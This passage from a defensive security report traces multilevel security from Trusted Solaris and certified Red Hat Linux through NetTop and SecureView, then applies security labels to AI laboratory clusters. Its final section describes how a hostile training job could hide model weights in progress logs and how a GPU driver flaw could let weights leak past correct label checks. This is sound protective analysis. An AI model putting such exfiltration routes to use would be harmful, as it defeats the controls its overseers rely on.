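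Every combination of level and categories in use needs its own zone, which is manageable for three or four networks but much harder for analysts who work with dozens of compartments. SELinux avoids this difficulty by labeling each file separately, but its users face the shared-directory problems that zones prevent.

The zones share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. Mark Thacker of Sun said in Route Fifty's *Sun certifies Solaris for security label use* (2008) that the kernel "becomes an enforcement point".

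### The 2007 and 2008 certificates

Both products met the Labeled Security Protection Profile (LSPP) at EAL4, with an additional check of how the companies fixed flaws. They also met separate profiles for discretionary access control and administrative roles.

| | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 | Solaris 10 11/06 with Trusted Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Company | IBM, working with Red Hat | Sun |
| Laboratory | atsec, United States | CGI, Canada |
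| Certification report | June 7, 2007 | June 11, 2008 |
| Time since the product's release | About 3 months | About 19 months |
| Hardware | IBM servers, from PC-type machines to mainframes | Sun workstations and servers, and AMD and Intel machines |
| Graphical desktop | Excluded | Included, with labeled windows |

IBM and Red Hat did most of the certification work on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 while it was still in development, so buyers waited only a few months for a certified version, far less time than buyers of Trusted Solaris and Multics had waited. Datamation's *IBM Helps Red Hat to EAL 4 Certification* dates the start of the work to September 2005, 21 months before the certificate. The first draft of IBM and atsec's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux Version 5 Security Target* (2007), the document that defines what the evaluators will check, is from July 2005.

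IBM also saved effort by adapting public test programs from the Linux Test Project. According to NIAP's *Validation Report IBM Red Hat Enterprise Linux Version 5* (2007), atsec repeated IBM's automated tests and added a few of its own, including one that checked that the SELinux policy followed the Bell-LaPadula rules and another that checked that no unevaluated program could override them.

Dan Frye of IBM told InternetNews.com, in an article republished by Datamation, that the cost was "significant" but gave no figure. He expected good sales because customers had asked for a Linux alternative to Trusted Solaris. IBM did not plan to go beyond EAL4 because he saw no significant market above it. Hewlett-Packard obtained a second certificate for the same release on its own hardware, valid from June 26, 2007, to September 6, 2012, according to sec-certs' *Red Hat Enterprise Linux Version 5*.

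Sun could also reuse earlier work, because standard Solaris 10 11/06 already had an EAL4 certificate that did not cover labels. CGI reran penetration tests from that evaluation. Communications Security Establishment Canada's *EAL 4+ Evaluation of Solaris 10 Release 11/06 Trusted Extensions* (2008) does not give a start date for the second evaluation, so the 19 months show how long customers waited, but not how long the evaluators worked.

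The Red Hat certificate covered a narrow configuration. Users could log in only with passwords, administrators could not load or remove device drivers after startup, and the network had to be closed. The Client edition, which Red Hat sold for desktops, qualified only when set up as a server without a graphical desktop. The certified system therefore could not replace an analyst's compartmented mode workstation, whereas Solaris still offered labeled windows.

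The certificate also covered two modes, one in which SELinux enforced labels and one in which it ignored them and an administrator could turn SELinux off. A customer could therefore run a certified Red Hat server with no mandatory access control.

### B1 functions against cooperative users

Because LSPP carried over the functions of class B1, both products offered much the same protection as a B1 system. LSPP required only EAL3, so both companies exceeded it by one level.

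Neither certificate is evidence of protection against a determined attacker. NIAP lists a "relatively benign environment" among the conditions for using Red Hat Enterprise Linux. The Canadian report assumes that administrators will be neither careless nor hostile and that authorized users will cooperate, which excludes the malicious user who worried the Anderson panel. It also makes the customer responsible for preventing anyone from impersonating a workstation or altering data in transit between machines.

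The Solaris report describes a slightly less benign environment than the Red Hat report, since it also assumes that the data is valuable enough to attract moderately intensive attacks. However, CGI's penetration testing was limited. Its evaluators examined the detailed design but only part of the source code, and found nothing exploitable in the intended environment.

The main problem is the size of the kernels, which closer examination would not have solved. Linux and Solaris each have millions of lines of kernel code, including device drivers, and all of it runs with full privileges. An attacker who exploits a bug in a driver can switch off the label checks or change the labels. SELinux can make such bugs harder to reach by restricting which kernel operations each program may use, but it is part of the kernel and cannot protect itself from the rest of the kernel code. The evaluators also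 did not have to analyze covert channels, a step the Orange Book required from B2 upward and the Common Criteria from EAL5 upward.

These limits matter less where every user has a clearance and the main risk is a mistake, as at the Air Force Data Services Center. They matter more in a guard, which hostile traffic can reach. Yet IBM's announcement, published in Government Technology, gave the cross-domain products of Trusted Computer Solutions as an example of what the certified Linux would support, and the separation in such a product could be no stronger than the Linux kernel.

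### What remains in 2026

The certificates have expired. The last day of the Solaris certificate was September 29, 2015, according to sec-certs. sec-certs' *Labeled Security Protection Profile, Version 1.b* lists LSPP as archived since September 16, 2007, three months after Red Hat received its certificate. Sun still received its certificate the following year, probably because the evaluation was already under way. NIAP's current profile for operating systems has no objective for separating classifications, so an American evaluation under it would not test whether the labels work.

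Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 still offers the MLS policy as an optional package. To turn it on, an administrator installs the package, changes two settings, relabels every file and restarts the machine. Red Hat says the policy meets "a very narrow set of security requirements" in places such as the military, and tells customers not to use it on a system that runs the X Window System. It also warns that most systems report many denials after the policy is turned on, some of them hard to fix, and that the machine may fail to start. It therefore advises administrators to begin in a mode that records violations without blocking them.

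Support is weaker elsewhere. Oracle, which sells its own version of Linux, did not support enforcing the MLS policy on one of its kernels. *SELinux in enforcing mode with the MLS policy not supported* lists errors in mounting file systems and a likely freeze during startup, and recommends the "targeted" policy, which mainly confines system services. Both policies use the same SELinux code, but developers and customers run the targeted policy every day and so find its faults quickly, while faults in the MLS policy can go unnoticed.

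Solaris 11.4 still includes Trusted Extensions, but without the multilevel desktop, according to Oracle (2020). Oracle does not list Trusted Extensions among the features it may remove in future updates. Standard Solaris 11.4 can now label files and processes too, but it lets a process write to an object with a lower label. A Trojan horse could exploit this, so the standard labels are not a substitute for Trusted Extensions.

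The trusted desktop depended on version 2 of GNOME, a free desktop environment, and GNOME's developers had stopped supporting that version by 2015. Oracle's engineers saw no obvious way to add labels to version 3, so they removed the trusted desktop from the Solaris source code that year. Customers who upgraded to Solaris 11.4 in 2018 lost the desktop.

In 2019 a Solaris reseller, Dynamic Systems, hired Glenn Faden, the original architect of Trusted Solaris and Trusted Extensions, to rebuild the labeled desktop on another desktop environment. Dynamic Systems' *History of Trusted Extensions Desktop (TED)* says he restored the label checks in the X server and then moved over the Selection Manager and the trusted stripe. The company does not name the customers, but its project is good evidence that some organizations still depended on labeled windows more than a decade after the certificate.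 There were too few of them to keep Oracle interested.

Neither Red Hat nor Oracle publishes a list of sites that use these modes. Most of these sites are probably defense and intelligence agencies and their suppliers, given Red Hat's description of the policy and the products IBM expected to run on it.

### Confining programs instead of people

Mandatory access control itself now runs on billions of devices, though their owners have no security clearances and few know that the controls exist. Android has enforced SELinux rules throughout the system since version 5.0 in 2014, and Apple's phones and computers use a framework derived from TrustedBSD.

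These systems use type rules to confine programs. If an attacker takes over the part of Android that plays video, for example, the rules still block its access to most of the user's data. The manufacturer writes the policy once for a known set of system programs, tests it on every model and ships it to everyone. A site with clearances, by contrast, has to fit its own users, documents and applications to the labels, and someone has to approve every transfer to a lower level.

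The category field of the old military label is also used for confinement. Android has a single sensitivity level and uses categories to keep apps and user profiles apart. Red Hat's targeted policy uses them to separate virtual machines and containers, normally giving each one a pair of categories out of 1,024. There are 523,776 such pairs and none includes another, so under the dominance rule two containers with different pairs cannot read each other's files, even if both run the same program under the same type.

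This history also helps to explain why multilevel systems sold badly in the 1990s. By 2007 customers could get labels in a mainstream Linux product, on current servers, with a certificate three months after release, but use remained narrow. The lack of a certified Linux desktop was part of the reason, but Solaris had a certified desktop and Oracle later dropped it. Weak demand and the difficulty of running ordinary applications under the rules therefore explain the poor sales better than price or delay.

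## Separate systems for each level on one machine

Many agencies gave analysts who worked at several classifications an ordinary PC for each network. In the 2000s the agencies began to replace these PCs with one machine that offers a separate Windows or Linux desktop for each classification. The desktops run either on the analyst's own PC, under a hypervisor (also called a virtual machine monitor), or on servers, in which case the analyst uses them through a thin client, which is little more than a screen and keyboard.

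Meushaw and Simard write in *NetTop Eight Years Later* that the developers of NetTop, an NSA system of this kind, named the arrangement "Multiple Single Level" partly because people kept confusing it with multilevel security. The confusion persists because agencies and vendors often call these products multilevel.

### A Secret document and a Secret reply

Suppose an analyst is writing a Top Secret assessment. She has to consult a Secret document and send its author a Secret reply.

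| Step | Multilevel workstation | Separate desktops |
|---|---|---|
| Find the document | One search from her Top Secret session can cover both levels | She searches again on the Secret desktop |
| Read it | The Top Secret session opens the original, read-only | She opens it on the Secret desktop |
| Quote it in the assessment | She copies the text upward | She retypes it, or a transfer system copies it to the Top Secret network |
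| Write the reply | She opens a Secret window or session | She writes it on the Secret desktop |
| Add a harmless sentence from the assessment | A trusted program asks her to confirm the downgrade | The sentence has to pass through a guard or a review process outside the desktops |

Separate desktops may be easier to use than a multilevel system for someone who only reads and answers mail. The Secret mail program runs on an all-Secret system, so it avoids the failures that mandatory labels cause in ordinary programs. Separate desktops have disadvantages when information has to move between levels.

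### What users expect from a hypervisor

Paul Karger, who had tested Multics for the Air Force and worked on Digital's VAX kernel, wrote in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors* (2005) that users want to read lower-level data without keeping a copy of it at every level, and that they sometimes need to downgrade information within minutes. In his example, a spy reports that the enemy will attack at dawn, and an analyst has to remove every clue to the spy's identity before sending the warning to troops with lower clearances.

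If a hypervisor only isolates its virtual machines, each level needs its own copy of shared data, and someone has to keep the copies up to date. An ordinary network link from Secret to Top Secret would leak information, because the Top Secret machine would have to acknowledge each packet, and the acknowledgments would carry information down to Secret. A one-way link avoids the leak but needs a trusted device in the middle. That device must keep accepting data even when the receiver is busy, so it may have to store hours or days of traffic.

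Karger proposed a file store inside the hypervisor or in a trusted virtual machine. The Secret system could read and write a virtual disk while the Top Secret system could only read it, so both would use the same copy. The store could also freeze a file while someone reviewed it for downgrading, then change its label in a single step. The VAX kernel had already shared disks between virtual machines in a similar way. Karger expected such a store to cost about as much as a one-way network and to be much more useful.

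He thought that isolation alone made sense only on expensive mainframes, because desktop users could buy more PCs and anyone with an isolating hypervisor would "almost immediately" want to move data between its partitions. He misjudged demand because he underestimated the cost and inconvenience of having many PCs at one desk. Later programs did keep adding ways to work across levels, as his point about moving data suggested they would.

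### NetTop

In 1999 the NSA's advisory board gave the agency's researchers a year to find a safe way to use commercial software on sensitive networks. Route Fifty's *NSA develops cross-domain for the masses* (2007) adds that the NSA had failed in the early 1990s to persuade software vendors to improve their security.

The researchers ran VMware, a commercial hypervisor, on top of a locked-down Linux system that became known as SELinux. NSA's *Tech Trend Notes* (2000) describes one prototype, a laptop with a 500-megahertz processor and four virtual machines. Two ran Windows, one encrypted network traffic and one filtered it. The classified Windows system could reach the network only through the encrypting machine, so a virus in Windows could not bypass the encryption. The NSA, which gave no measurements, noticed only a slight slowdown from virtualization itself. Adding virtual machines caused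 a more serious slowdown, which extra memory could reduce.

The researchers had also designed a "Regrader", a central server that would check, clean and log any data a user moved between levels. The NSA's product plan left out these transfers and allowed only adjacent levels, such as Secret and Top Secret.

Seven NSA evaluators attacked NetTop for ten weeks. They could crash a virtual machine, but not the host or the other virtual machines. In 2001, 15 interns spent 12 weeks on network attacks and also found no fatal flaw. They endorsed NetTop for separating Top Secret from Secret but were reluctant to approve a connection to unclassified networks as well.

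After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US Central Command needed access to many coalition networks but was short of space and power. The NSA built the command a version of its virtual-machine system that could reach six networks. Users liked it, but the support staff did not, and the NSA had not arranged round-the-clock help. When one copy of Windows crashed, an experienced operator pressed the computer's reset button, which restarted all the virtual machines.

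Formal approval took more than 18 months from the start of that work, and it covered only the combination of Top Secret and Secret. Intelligence agencies then required another accreditation. Meushaw and Simard wrote in 2008 that agencies had fielded "several thousands" of NetTops.

Separate desktops solved the application problem but did not create a market outside defense. The NSA had hoped that businesses would also buy NetTop and bring down its price. It licensed the design to Hewlett-Packard in 2002 and to Trusted Computer Solutions about two years later, but both companies sold mainly to the government and earned much of their money from services.

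### The High Assurance Platform

The NSA's next program, the High Assurance Platform, had more ambitious goals. *High Assurance Platform (HAP)* (Dobry, 2009) lists the goals of handling Unclassified through Top Secret data on one machine and moving data securely between those levels. The program used hardware that checks whether a computer is running only authorized software, according to NSA's *Using Trusted Computing Technologies to Provide Security in a Connected World*.

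eWeek's *Its No Secret* reported that General Dynamics and VMware agreed to build a workstation with up to six virtual machines. General Dynamics put the technology into a product called TVE. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TVE Trusted Multilevel Computing Solution* says that TVE is approved for Top Secret and Secret environments and lowers the cost of ownership, but gives no sales or savings figures.

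### Thin clients at the Defense Intelligence Agency

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) moved its analysts' desktops onto servers. Chen (2006), in *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin*, reports that some of its analysts had been using as many as 11 networks. The agency's trusted workstation program gave them Sun Ray terminals connected to servers that ran Trusted Solaris. Each server was physically connected to every network, and the analyst could open a Windows or Solaris desktop.

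Ten thousand people were using the terminals by May 2006, and the program planned to add 8,000 more by late 2008. No known program for compartmented mode workstations had nearly as many users. The program used a true multilevel operating system, Trusted Solaris, but many users shared each server, so Sun needed to supply relatively few copies. Most analysts used Trusted Solaris only to reach ordinary Windows desktops.

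The program manager, Ryan Durante, called the savings "phenomenal" but gave no figure. He said many were indirect, such as lower costs for administration, power and cooling.

The program had a separate tool for moving documents between networks. The tool enforced a Defense Department rule that a document must pass two reviews before it moves, according to Network Computing's *Reason To Share*. In the example above, the analyst could write her own Secret reply without these reviews, but a sentence copied from the Top Secret assessment would need both.

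Trusted Computer Solutions, which supplied software for the DIA program, also sold a thin client that ran on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5. The Coast Guard accredited it in 2008 for switching between a Secret and an unclassified network. The company called it the first thin client certified for both, according to Route Fifty's *TCS thin client SABI-certified* (2008). IBM had expected certified Linux to be used in this way.

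### SecureView

SecureView began when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked for a secure workstation within ten months. The Air Force Research Laboratory compared more than a dozen designs and chose Citrix's XenClient, a version of the open-source hypervisor Xen. The laboratory's *SecureView Overview* (2013) describes the result.

Xen runs directly on the hardware. Separate service virtual machines handle the network cards and the encrypted connections, and SELinux limits what each can do. At every start, the processor measures the core software and compares the result with a record in a security chip. The machine releases the keys that unlock its configuration and lets the Windows desktops start only if the two match.

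The laboratory began working with Intel and Citrix in early 2010, and SecureView received its first authorization to operate in August 2011. That took much less time than NetTop or the high-class Orange Book evaluations did. But an authorization, unlike an A1 rating, does not require design proofs.

SecureView 2.0 could show windows from several levels on one screen, with colored borders. Other companies offered email and search programs that combined results from several virtual machines. The email program transferred only descriptive data about each message, and the search program opened each result at its original level. The analyst can therefore see one list, which partly meets the need for combined search. She still can't open the Secret original from her Top Secret desktop, and the programs that build the list add another path between levels that someone has to check.

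### Cost per desk

In 2013 the laboratory quoted $795 for a suitable PC and $249 for the hypervisor license with a year of maintenance, a total of $1,044 per desk before options and installation. Continuing support cost as little as $25 per seat for large orders. By comparison, Sun charged $995 in 1996 for its labeled system alone.

The briefing also includes Intel's estimate that, for 10,000 users, SecureView would cost up to 67 percent less than separate PCs and 45 percent less than thin clients that reach several networks. Intel sold the processors that SecureView required, and it counted the time analysts lost waiting for slow servers as a cost, which is hard to measure. The saving over separate PCs is plausible, but the comparison with thin clients is weaker.

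Later contracts suggest that support costs more than $25. A one-year order from January 2025 allowed up to $48.8 million for SecureView support, and the balances in HigherGov's *FA875025DB001-FA875025FB003* imply that the government committed about $8 million of it. That is roughly $450 for each of the 18,000 workstations the contractor reports. This figure is only a rough guide because the order may also have covered installations and other work.

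### In service in 2025 and 2026

SecureView is still in use. Wetsig (2022) reported in *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government* that it had more than 16,000 users, twice as many as in 2017, and that some sites had over 30 networks on one workstation. In January 2025 the contractor, Assured Information Security, won a ten-year contract worth up to $300 million to continue the work. Washington Technology's *Assured Information Security wins $300M Air Force recompete* (2025) calls SecureView the government's current standard for this kind of access. The figures in the table come from *SecureView*, a post that Adam, one of the company's directors, wrote after the award.

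The thin-client approach also continues. Everfox now sells the Trusted Thin Client that Trusted Computer Solutions developed, and announced in February 2026 that Microsoft had approved it for all Azure clouds. According to ExecutiveBiz, the NSA has added MESA, a related Everfox platform, to its list of approved products. In August 2026, Everfox partnered with Kasm Technologies to provide workspaces that span several networks (Bennet, 2026, *Kasm, Everfox to Provide Agencies Cross Domain Access*).

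| System | Reported scale | Source of the figure | Evidence of recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA trusted workstation | 10,000 users in 2006 | Program staff, in Chen | The Air Force listed version 4.1.1 in 2013 |
| NetTop | "Several thousands" by 2008 | Its NSA inventors, Meushaw and Simard | Name used for a thin client in 2009 |
| TVE | None published | None | An undated product page |
| SecureView | Over 18,000 workstations at more than 85 sites in 2025 | The contractor, in Adam | Contract runs to January 2035 |
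| Trusted Thin Client | None published | None | Approvals and a partnership in 2026 |

The counts come from people who built or ran the systems, but the contracts support the claim that SecureView is widely used. The contracts also show that it has remained a government product, as NetTop did.

### Is a hypervisor easier to trust?

An isolating hypervisor has to keep a few large things apart, mainly memory, disks and devices, while a labeled operating system has to apply its rules correctly to every file, window and message. As with the VAX kernel, breaking into one desktop does not by itself expose the others. Agencies can update Windows without changing the software that separates the levels, which should reduce the need for new evaluations.

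Karger (2009) accepted only part of this argument. In *Securing Virtual Machine Monitors*, he pointed out that a system in a virtual machine can never be as secure as the same system on its own computer, because its security also depends on the hypervisor. A small hypervisor may control sharing better than an ordinary operating system, but he thought modern hypervisors had become much too large and complex. Compared with separate PCs, then, these products give up some security to save money and space.

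NetTop's design was especially open to this criticism. In *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, Robin and Irvine (2000) warned against running a high-security hypervisor on a commercial operating system, because any flaw in the host would expose every virtual machine. In one test, a simple search command on the host took seconds to find a sensitive string in a virtual disk of about 300 megabytes. They also found that 17 of the Pentium's roughly 250 instructions could not be virtualized cleanly, so hypervisors needed complicated workarounds.

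NetTop's designers allowed no user accounts or other applications on the host and made it unreachable from the network. They also intended the system for places where everyone was cleared for the most sensitive data on the machine. These precautions reduced the risk, but Karger still rejected the NSA's description of NetTop as "high assurance" because Linux was too complex to earn such a rating.

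SecureView avoids several of these weaknesses. It needs no host operating system, and newer Intel processors have built-in support for virtual machines and restrict which memory a device can reach, as SCOMP's protection module did. But its hypervisor, Xen, is still a large commodity product. The Air Force cited the more than 25,000 code submissions in Xen 4.0 as a reason to choose it. Many developers may find more bugs, but an evaluator has to keep up with the changes.

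Displaying windows from several levels together requires additional trusted software to combine the images and send each keystroke to the right desktop. This software handles data from every level, as the X server did on labeled workstations. SecureView can give a virtual machine its own graphics hardware, but the combined display still needs trusted software.

Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues (2005), in *Building a General-Purpose Secure Virtual Machine Monitor*, added label checks to an IBM research hypervisor to control sharing between virtual machines. The checks took about 1,000 lines of code and caused almost no loss of speed. Virtual machines that share a processor or disk can still signal to each other through timing, so the researchers recommended separate computers wherever an organization must rule out timing channels completely.

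## What labels would have to cover in an AI laboratory

Military labels stop people from reading data above their clearance. In an AI laboratory, many people and programs need to use a model's weights every day but must not be able to copy them.

### A cluster and its labels

A simplified cluster for training and running models has four parts:

- Storage servers hold the weights as encrypted files, including checkpoints, the copies that a training job saves as it runs.
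- A scheduler receives jobs and decides which servers run them.
- GPU servers run Linux and contain the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic.
- A gateway leads to the office network, where staff and AI agents write code, start jobs and read results.

Suppose the laboratory uses two levels, Internal and Restricted, and two categories, Weights and Methods. Methods covers unpublished training techniques.

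| Data | Label | Who should read it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, test questions | Internal | All staff |
| Training code | Restricted {Methods} | Researchers |
| Weights | Restricted {Weights} | A few custodians |
| Scores, answers, progress logs | Internal | All staff |

Most jobs that need the model weights come from people who are not cleared to read them. In Multics, a process could never have a higher label than its user's clearance. An AI laboratory's scheduler would have to start jobs at labels above their users' clearances, which would make it a trusted subject.

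### One training job

A researcher wants to continue training a model from its last checkpoint:

1. She submits the job while working at Restricted {Methods}.
2. The scheduler starts it at Restricted {Weights, Methods}, the lowest label that dominates both the code and the weights.
3. The job reads the code, the checkpoint and the training data. Its label dominates all three.
4. It saves a new checkpoint, which takes the job's label, Restricted {Weights, Methods}.
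5. It tries to record the model's current error in a log that the researcher can read. The kernel refuses, because the log has a lower label.

In step 4 the weights have gained the Methods category, so a program cleared only for Weights can no longer load them unless a trusted program removes it. The extra category has some justification, because *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

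Step 5 requires another trusted program to release progress reports. A hostile training script could hide pieces of the weights in those reports, and larger reports would let it leak them faster. A terabyte of weights would take almost 8,000 years to leak at one four-byte number per second, but less than 12 days at a megabyte of text per second.

### One evaluation job

An AI agent on the office network now sends the new model 1,000 test questions, which are labeled Internal. The inference server, the program that loads the weights and generates answers, runs at Restricted {Weights, Methods}, so it may read the questions. But it computes the answers from the weights, so they all get the server's label and the agent cannot read them.

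Under the strict rules, anything computed from a model's weights would carry the Weights category. That would cover the model's answers, which are too many to review by hand, so a trusted program would have to release them automatically. It would also cover all the code, email and analysis produced by the laboratory's agents, since they are themselves models. Downgrading, an exception in most military systems, would become routine for almost all work.

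*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that labels GPU memory and avoids this problem with a special rule. Each region of memory belongs to one user or, if it holds weights, to the model. A small monitor launches every GPU program after checking that the program will not mix two users' data. When a program combines a user's text with the weights, the result belongs to the user.

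This rule lets answers out but would not protect the weights by itself. To process a token (a word or part of a word), a language model first looks up the matching row in a table of weights. Under GIFT's rule, the copied row would belong to the user. Shi and colleagues wanted to protect users from each other, so protecting the weights was outside their goal. A laboratory that adapted GIFT would also have to control which sequences of operations may lead to an output.

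GIFT shows that GPU memory can be labeled without slowing programs much. It reduced throughput by at most 5 percent, or 10.7 percent in a version that also used hardware encryption, whereas an earlier method of tracking data on GPUs made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. The gain came from analyzing each GPU program in advance. The researchers did this partly by hand for 29 families of programs, all used to run models rather than train them.

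### Agents whose labels keep rising

Other researchers have proposed labels for the data that AI agents handle, such as email and passwords. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) applies both Bell-LaPadula rules, using levels and categories. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels agents, their tools and the tools' results, and relies partly on a language model to assign the labels.

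These designs face the same difficulty as ADEPT-50, where a user's label rose with every file she opened. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet tell which inputs influenced a model's output, so the output has to carry every input's label. If an agent reads the training code and then answers an Internal bug report, its answer would be labeled Restricted {Methods}, even if the answer used nothing from the code.

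*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material, and the planning model sees at most restricted outputs from the quarantined one. SIGMA, the Navy's message system, did something similar when it passed only a message number to a lower level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much an output depends on each input. Such labels would reduce overclassification, but an estimate is a poor basis for a mandatory rule because a hostile program can search for cases where it is too low.

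### What falls inside the TCB

A fault in any of these parts could release the weights:

| Part of the TCB | Its role |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel on each GPU server | Compares the labels of files and processes |
| GPU driver and firmware | Control which process can reach which GPU memory |
| Network cards and their drivers | Can copy GPU memory directly to another server |
| Scheduler | Chooses each job's label and server |
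| Storage and key servers | Hold the encrypted weights and release the keys |
| Programs that release logs and answers | Move data to a lower label |
| Administrators' tools | Can replace any of the other parts |

The laboratory should keep the inference server off this list by having a separate, smaller program release the answers. Shi and colleagues counted 31 published vulnerabilities in vLLM, a popular inference server, and 3.6 million lines of code in vLLM and its dependencies. They used one of the flaws to take over a test server. When two users, Alice and Bob, then sent greetings at the same time, both received the reply meant for Alice.

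The GPU driver is harder to remove. *CloakLM* (2026), which is designed specifically to prevent theft of weights from GPU memory, still trusts the driver, the firmware and the rest of the GPU software.

### NVIDIA's driver

NVIDIA makes the GPUs in many of these clusters. Its Linux driver software has three main parts. The kernel modules run inside Linux with full privileges, and NVIDIA published their source code in May 2022. The libraries that programs use to reach the GPU, including most of the CUDA software, remain closed. So does the firmware, which runs on a small processor inside the GPU and now does much of the work the kernel modules used to do. Outsiders can therefore look for bugs in the modules but cannot examine everything that controls GPU memory.

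Shi and colleagues put the driver at 1.4 million lines. That figure probably covers only published code, because they list the size of the CUDA runtime, one of the closed libraries, as unknown. LOCK's entire TCB was about a twelfth the size of the driver. The driver is more than 100 times larger than the formally verified seL4 kernel, which has about 12,000 lines of C according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 microkernel*.

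Security updates for the driver appear several times a year, and the flaws they fix are serious:

- In October 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of flaws in NVIDIA's drivers and related products that could let a local attacker run code, gain privileges or read confidential data.
- AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) covers the next round of fixes.
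- In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 more flaws, and the worst had a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*.

One of the May flaws was in the kernel part of the driver. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* states that it could give a user improper access to GPU resources, possibly disclosing data and escalating privileges. GCVE, another vulnerability database, classes it as "Missing Authorization", meaning that the software did not check whether the user was allowed to do something, a check that a reference monitor must always make.

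Another of the May flaws, listed by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center, was a race condition, in which something can change after it is checked but before it is used. MIT's auditors had found the same type of flaw in Multics.

Shi and colleagues defend their reliance on CUDA partly by saying it had no published vulnerabilities in the past decade. That may be true of entries filed under one product name, but it is no reason to trust the kernel driver underneath.

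### How weights can leak past correct label checks

Suppose the evaluation job shares a GPU server with an Internal job that has nothing to do with the weights.

1. The evaluation job opens the file of weights. Linux compares the labels and allows it.
2. The job copies the weights into GPU memory. Linux has no labels for regions of that memory, and only the driver and firmware keep track of who may use each one.
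3. The Internal job opens the GPU as a device. Linux allows this too, because the job needs a GPU.
4. The Internal job asks the driver to map some GPU memory into its own address space. Because of a bug, the driver maps the region that contains the weights.
5. The Internal job reads the weights with ordinary instructions and saves them in an Internal file. Linux compares two Internal labels and allows the write.

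Linux made every label comparison correctly. The leak happened in step 4, where the kernel's rules depend on the driver.

An attacker who takes over the GPU driver can also turn off the label checks, as with any Linux driver. One of the driver's modules lets network cards read GPU memory directly. This speeds up training across many servers, but it also lets data leave a server without passing through the kernel's labeled networking code.

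A laboratory can prevent the leak in step 4 by giving each server one label at a time and clearing its memory between jobs. This resembles the periods processing that the Ware Report described in 1970, and it is easier on a large cluster than at a site with one mainframe. It does not stop a hostile job that is authorized to access the weights from attacking the driver and then sending them over the network, so something outside the server has to block that transfer.

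*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for GPUs and similar chips to deny the host computer access to their memory, whatever the host's software requests. It notes that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips this protection still depends on a secure area in the host's processor.

### The driver against B1, B2 and B3

Class B1 might be achievable if each server had a single label. The evaluators could then treat its GPUs as single-level devices, and the driver would not have to separate labels within GPU memory. NVIDIA would still have to show the evaluators its closed code, because a B1 evaluation included analysis of the source and object code. Fixing the flaws found in testing would be routine, since NVIDIA already fixes flaws several times a year. But as with other B1 systems, the rating would be little evidence that the system could resist a skilled attacker.

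At B2 the mandatory rules would have to cover everything a job can reach, directly or indirectly, including GPU memory. NVIDIA would need a formal policy model, a description of the driver's complete interface and a covert channel analysis. RAND (2024) includes covert channels between GPUs in the same machine among the attacks listed in its report on protecting model weights. The missing authorization check would also have directly violated the requirements, though NVIDIA could correct it.

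The driver fails B3, which required a trusted computing base small enough to analyze and free of code not needed for security. NVIDIA's May bulletin covers products for gamers, designers and data centers, so an AI laboratory probably gets code it never uses.

Formal proof would not solve this quickly. Before AI-written proofs, Trustworthy Systems estimated that verified software costs $200 to $400 per line, which comes to $280 million to $560 million for 1.4 million lines. AI agents may have made the work much cheaper, and NVIDIA could probably afford even the old price. The larger obstacles are that someone would have to specify what the driver should do, only NVIDIA could include the firmware, and both the driver and the firmware keep changing.

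NVIDIA has limited reason to redesign its driver for a few security-conscious customers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security for AI companies. But AI laboratories are much more important to NVIDIA than the Air Force was to Honeywell's computer business, so they might get changes that a defense agency could not.

### Years of evaluation, months between updates

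| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Multics evaluation for B2 | 33 months |
| Gemini evaluation, from the B3 start to the A1 report | Almost 7 years |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 certification, EAL4 with labels | 21 months, ending 3 months after release |
| From the announcement of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to that of Blackwell | 24 months |
| Between the driver security updates of October 2025, January 2026 and May 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
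| Between two consumer driver releases in spring 2026 | A few weeks |

TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* gives the dates for consumers. Data centers can upgrade more slowly because NVIDIA keeps fixing some older driver versions. AhnLab's January notice, for example, includes version 535, which first appeared in 2023. A laboratory could choose such a version, have it evaluated and accept only security fixes. But an evaluation as long as that of Multics would take up most of the version's supported life, and new GPUs would need a newer driver.

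The fixes would also be a problem, because they could interrupt work and, under the old rules, each one could invalidate the rating. In May 2026, OSG, which coordinates shared research computing, told administrators to update as soon as feasible, starting with machines that several users share or that run code from outsiders. It warned that some updates might require restarting jobs or whole servers (OSG 2026).

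In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, someone responsible for a financial customer's isolated GPU servers asked whether the patch was mandatory, since an attacker would need local access. An AI laboratory would have to install the patch even on servers isolated from the internet, because its staff and agents have local access every day.

Ratings maintenance and certifying systems during development, as was done for Red Hat, could shorten the wait for B1-level functional tests, but neither would give anyone time to understand a new driver with a million lines of code.

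### What the security levels require

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights, according to the attackers that a system can probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of AI companies and national security officials. Its requirements for access become much stricter at each level:

| Level | Attackers | Main requirements for access to weights |
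|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware security keys, logs of all sensitive actions, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people, few authorized users, software interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, protection of weights during computation |
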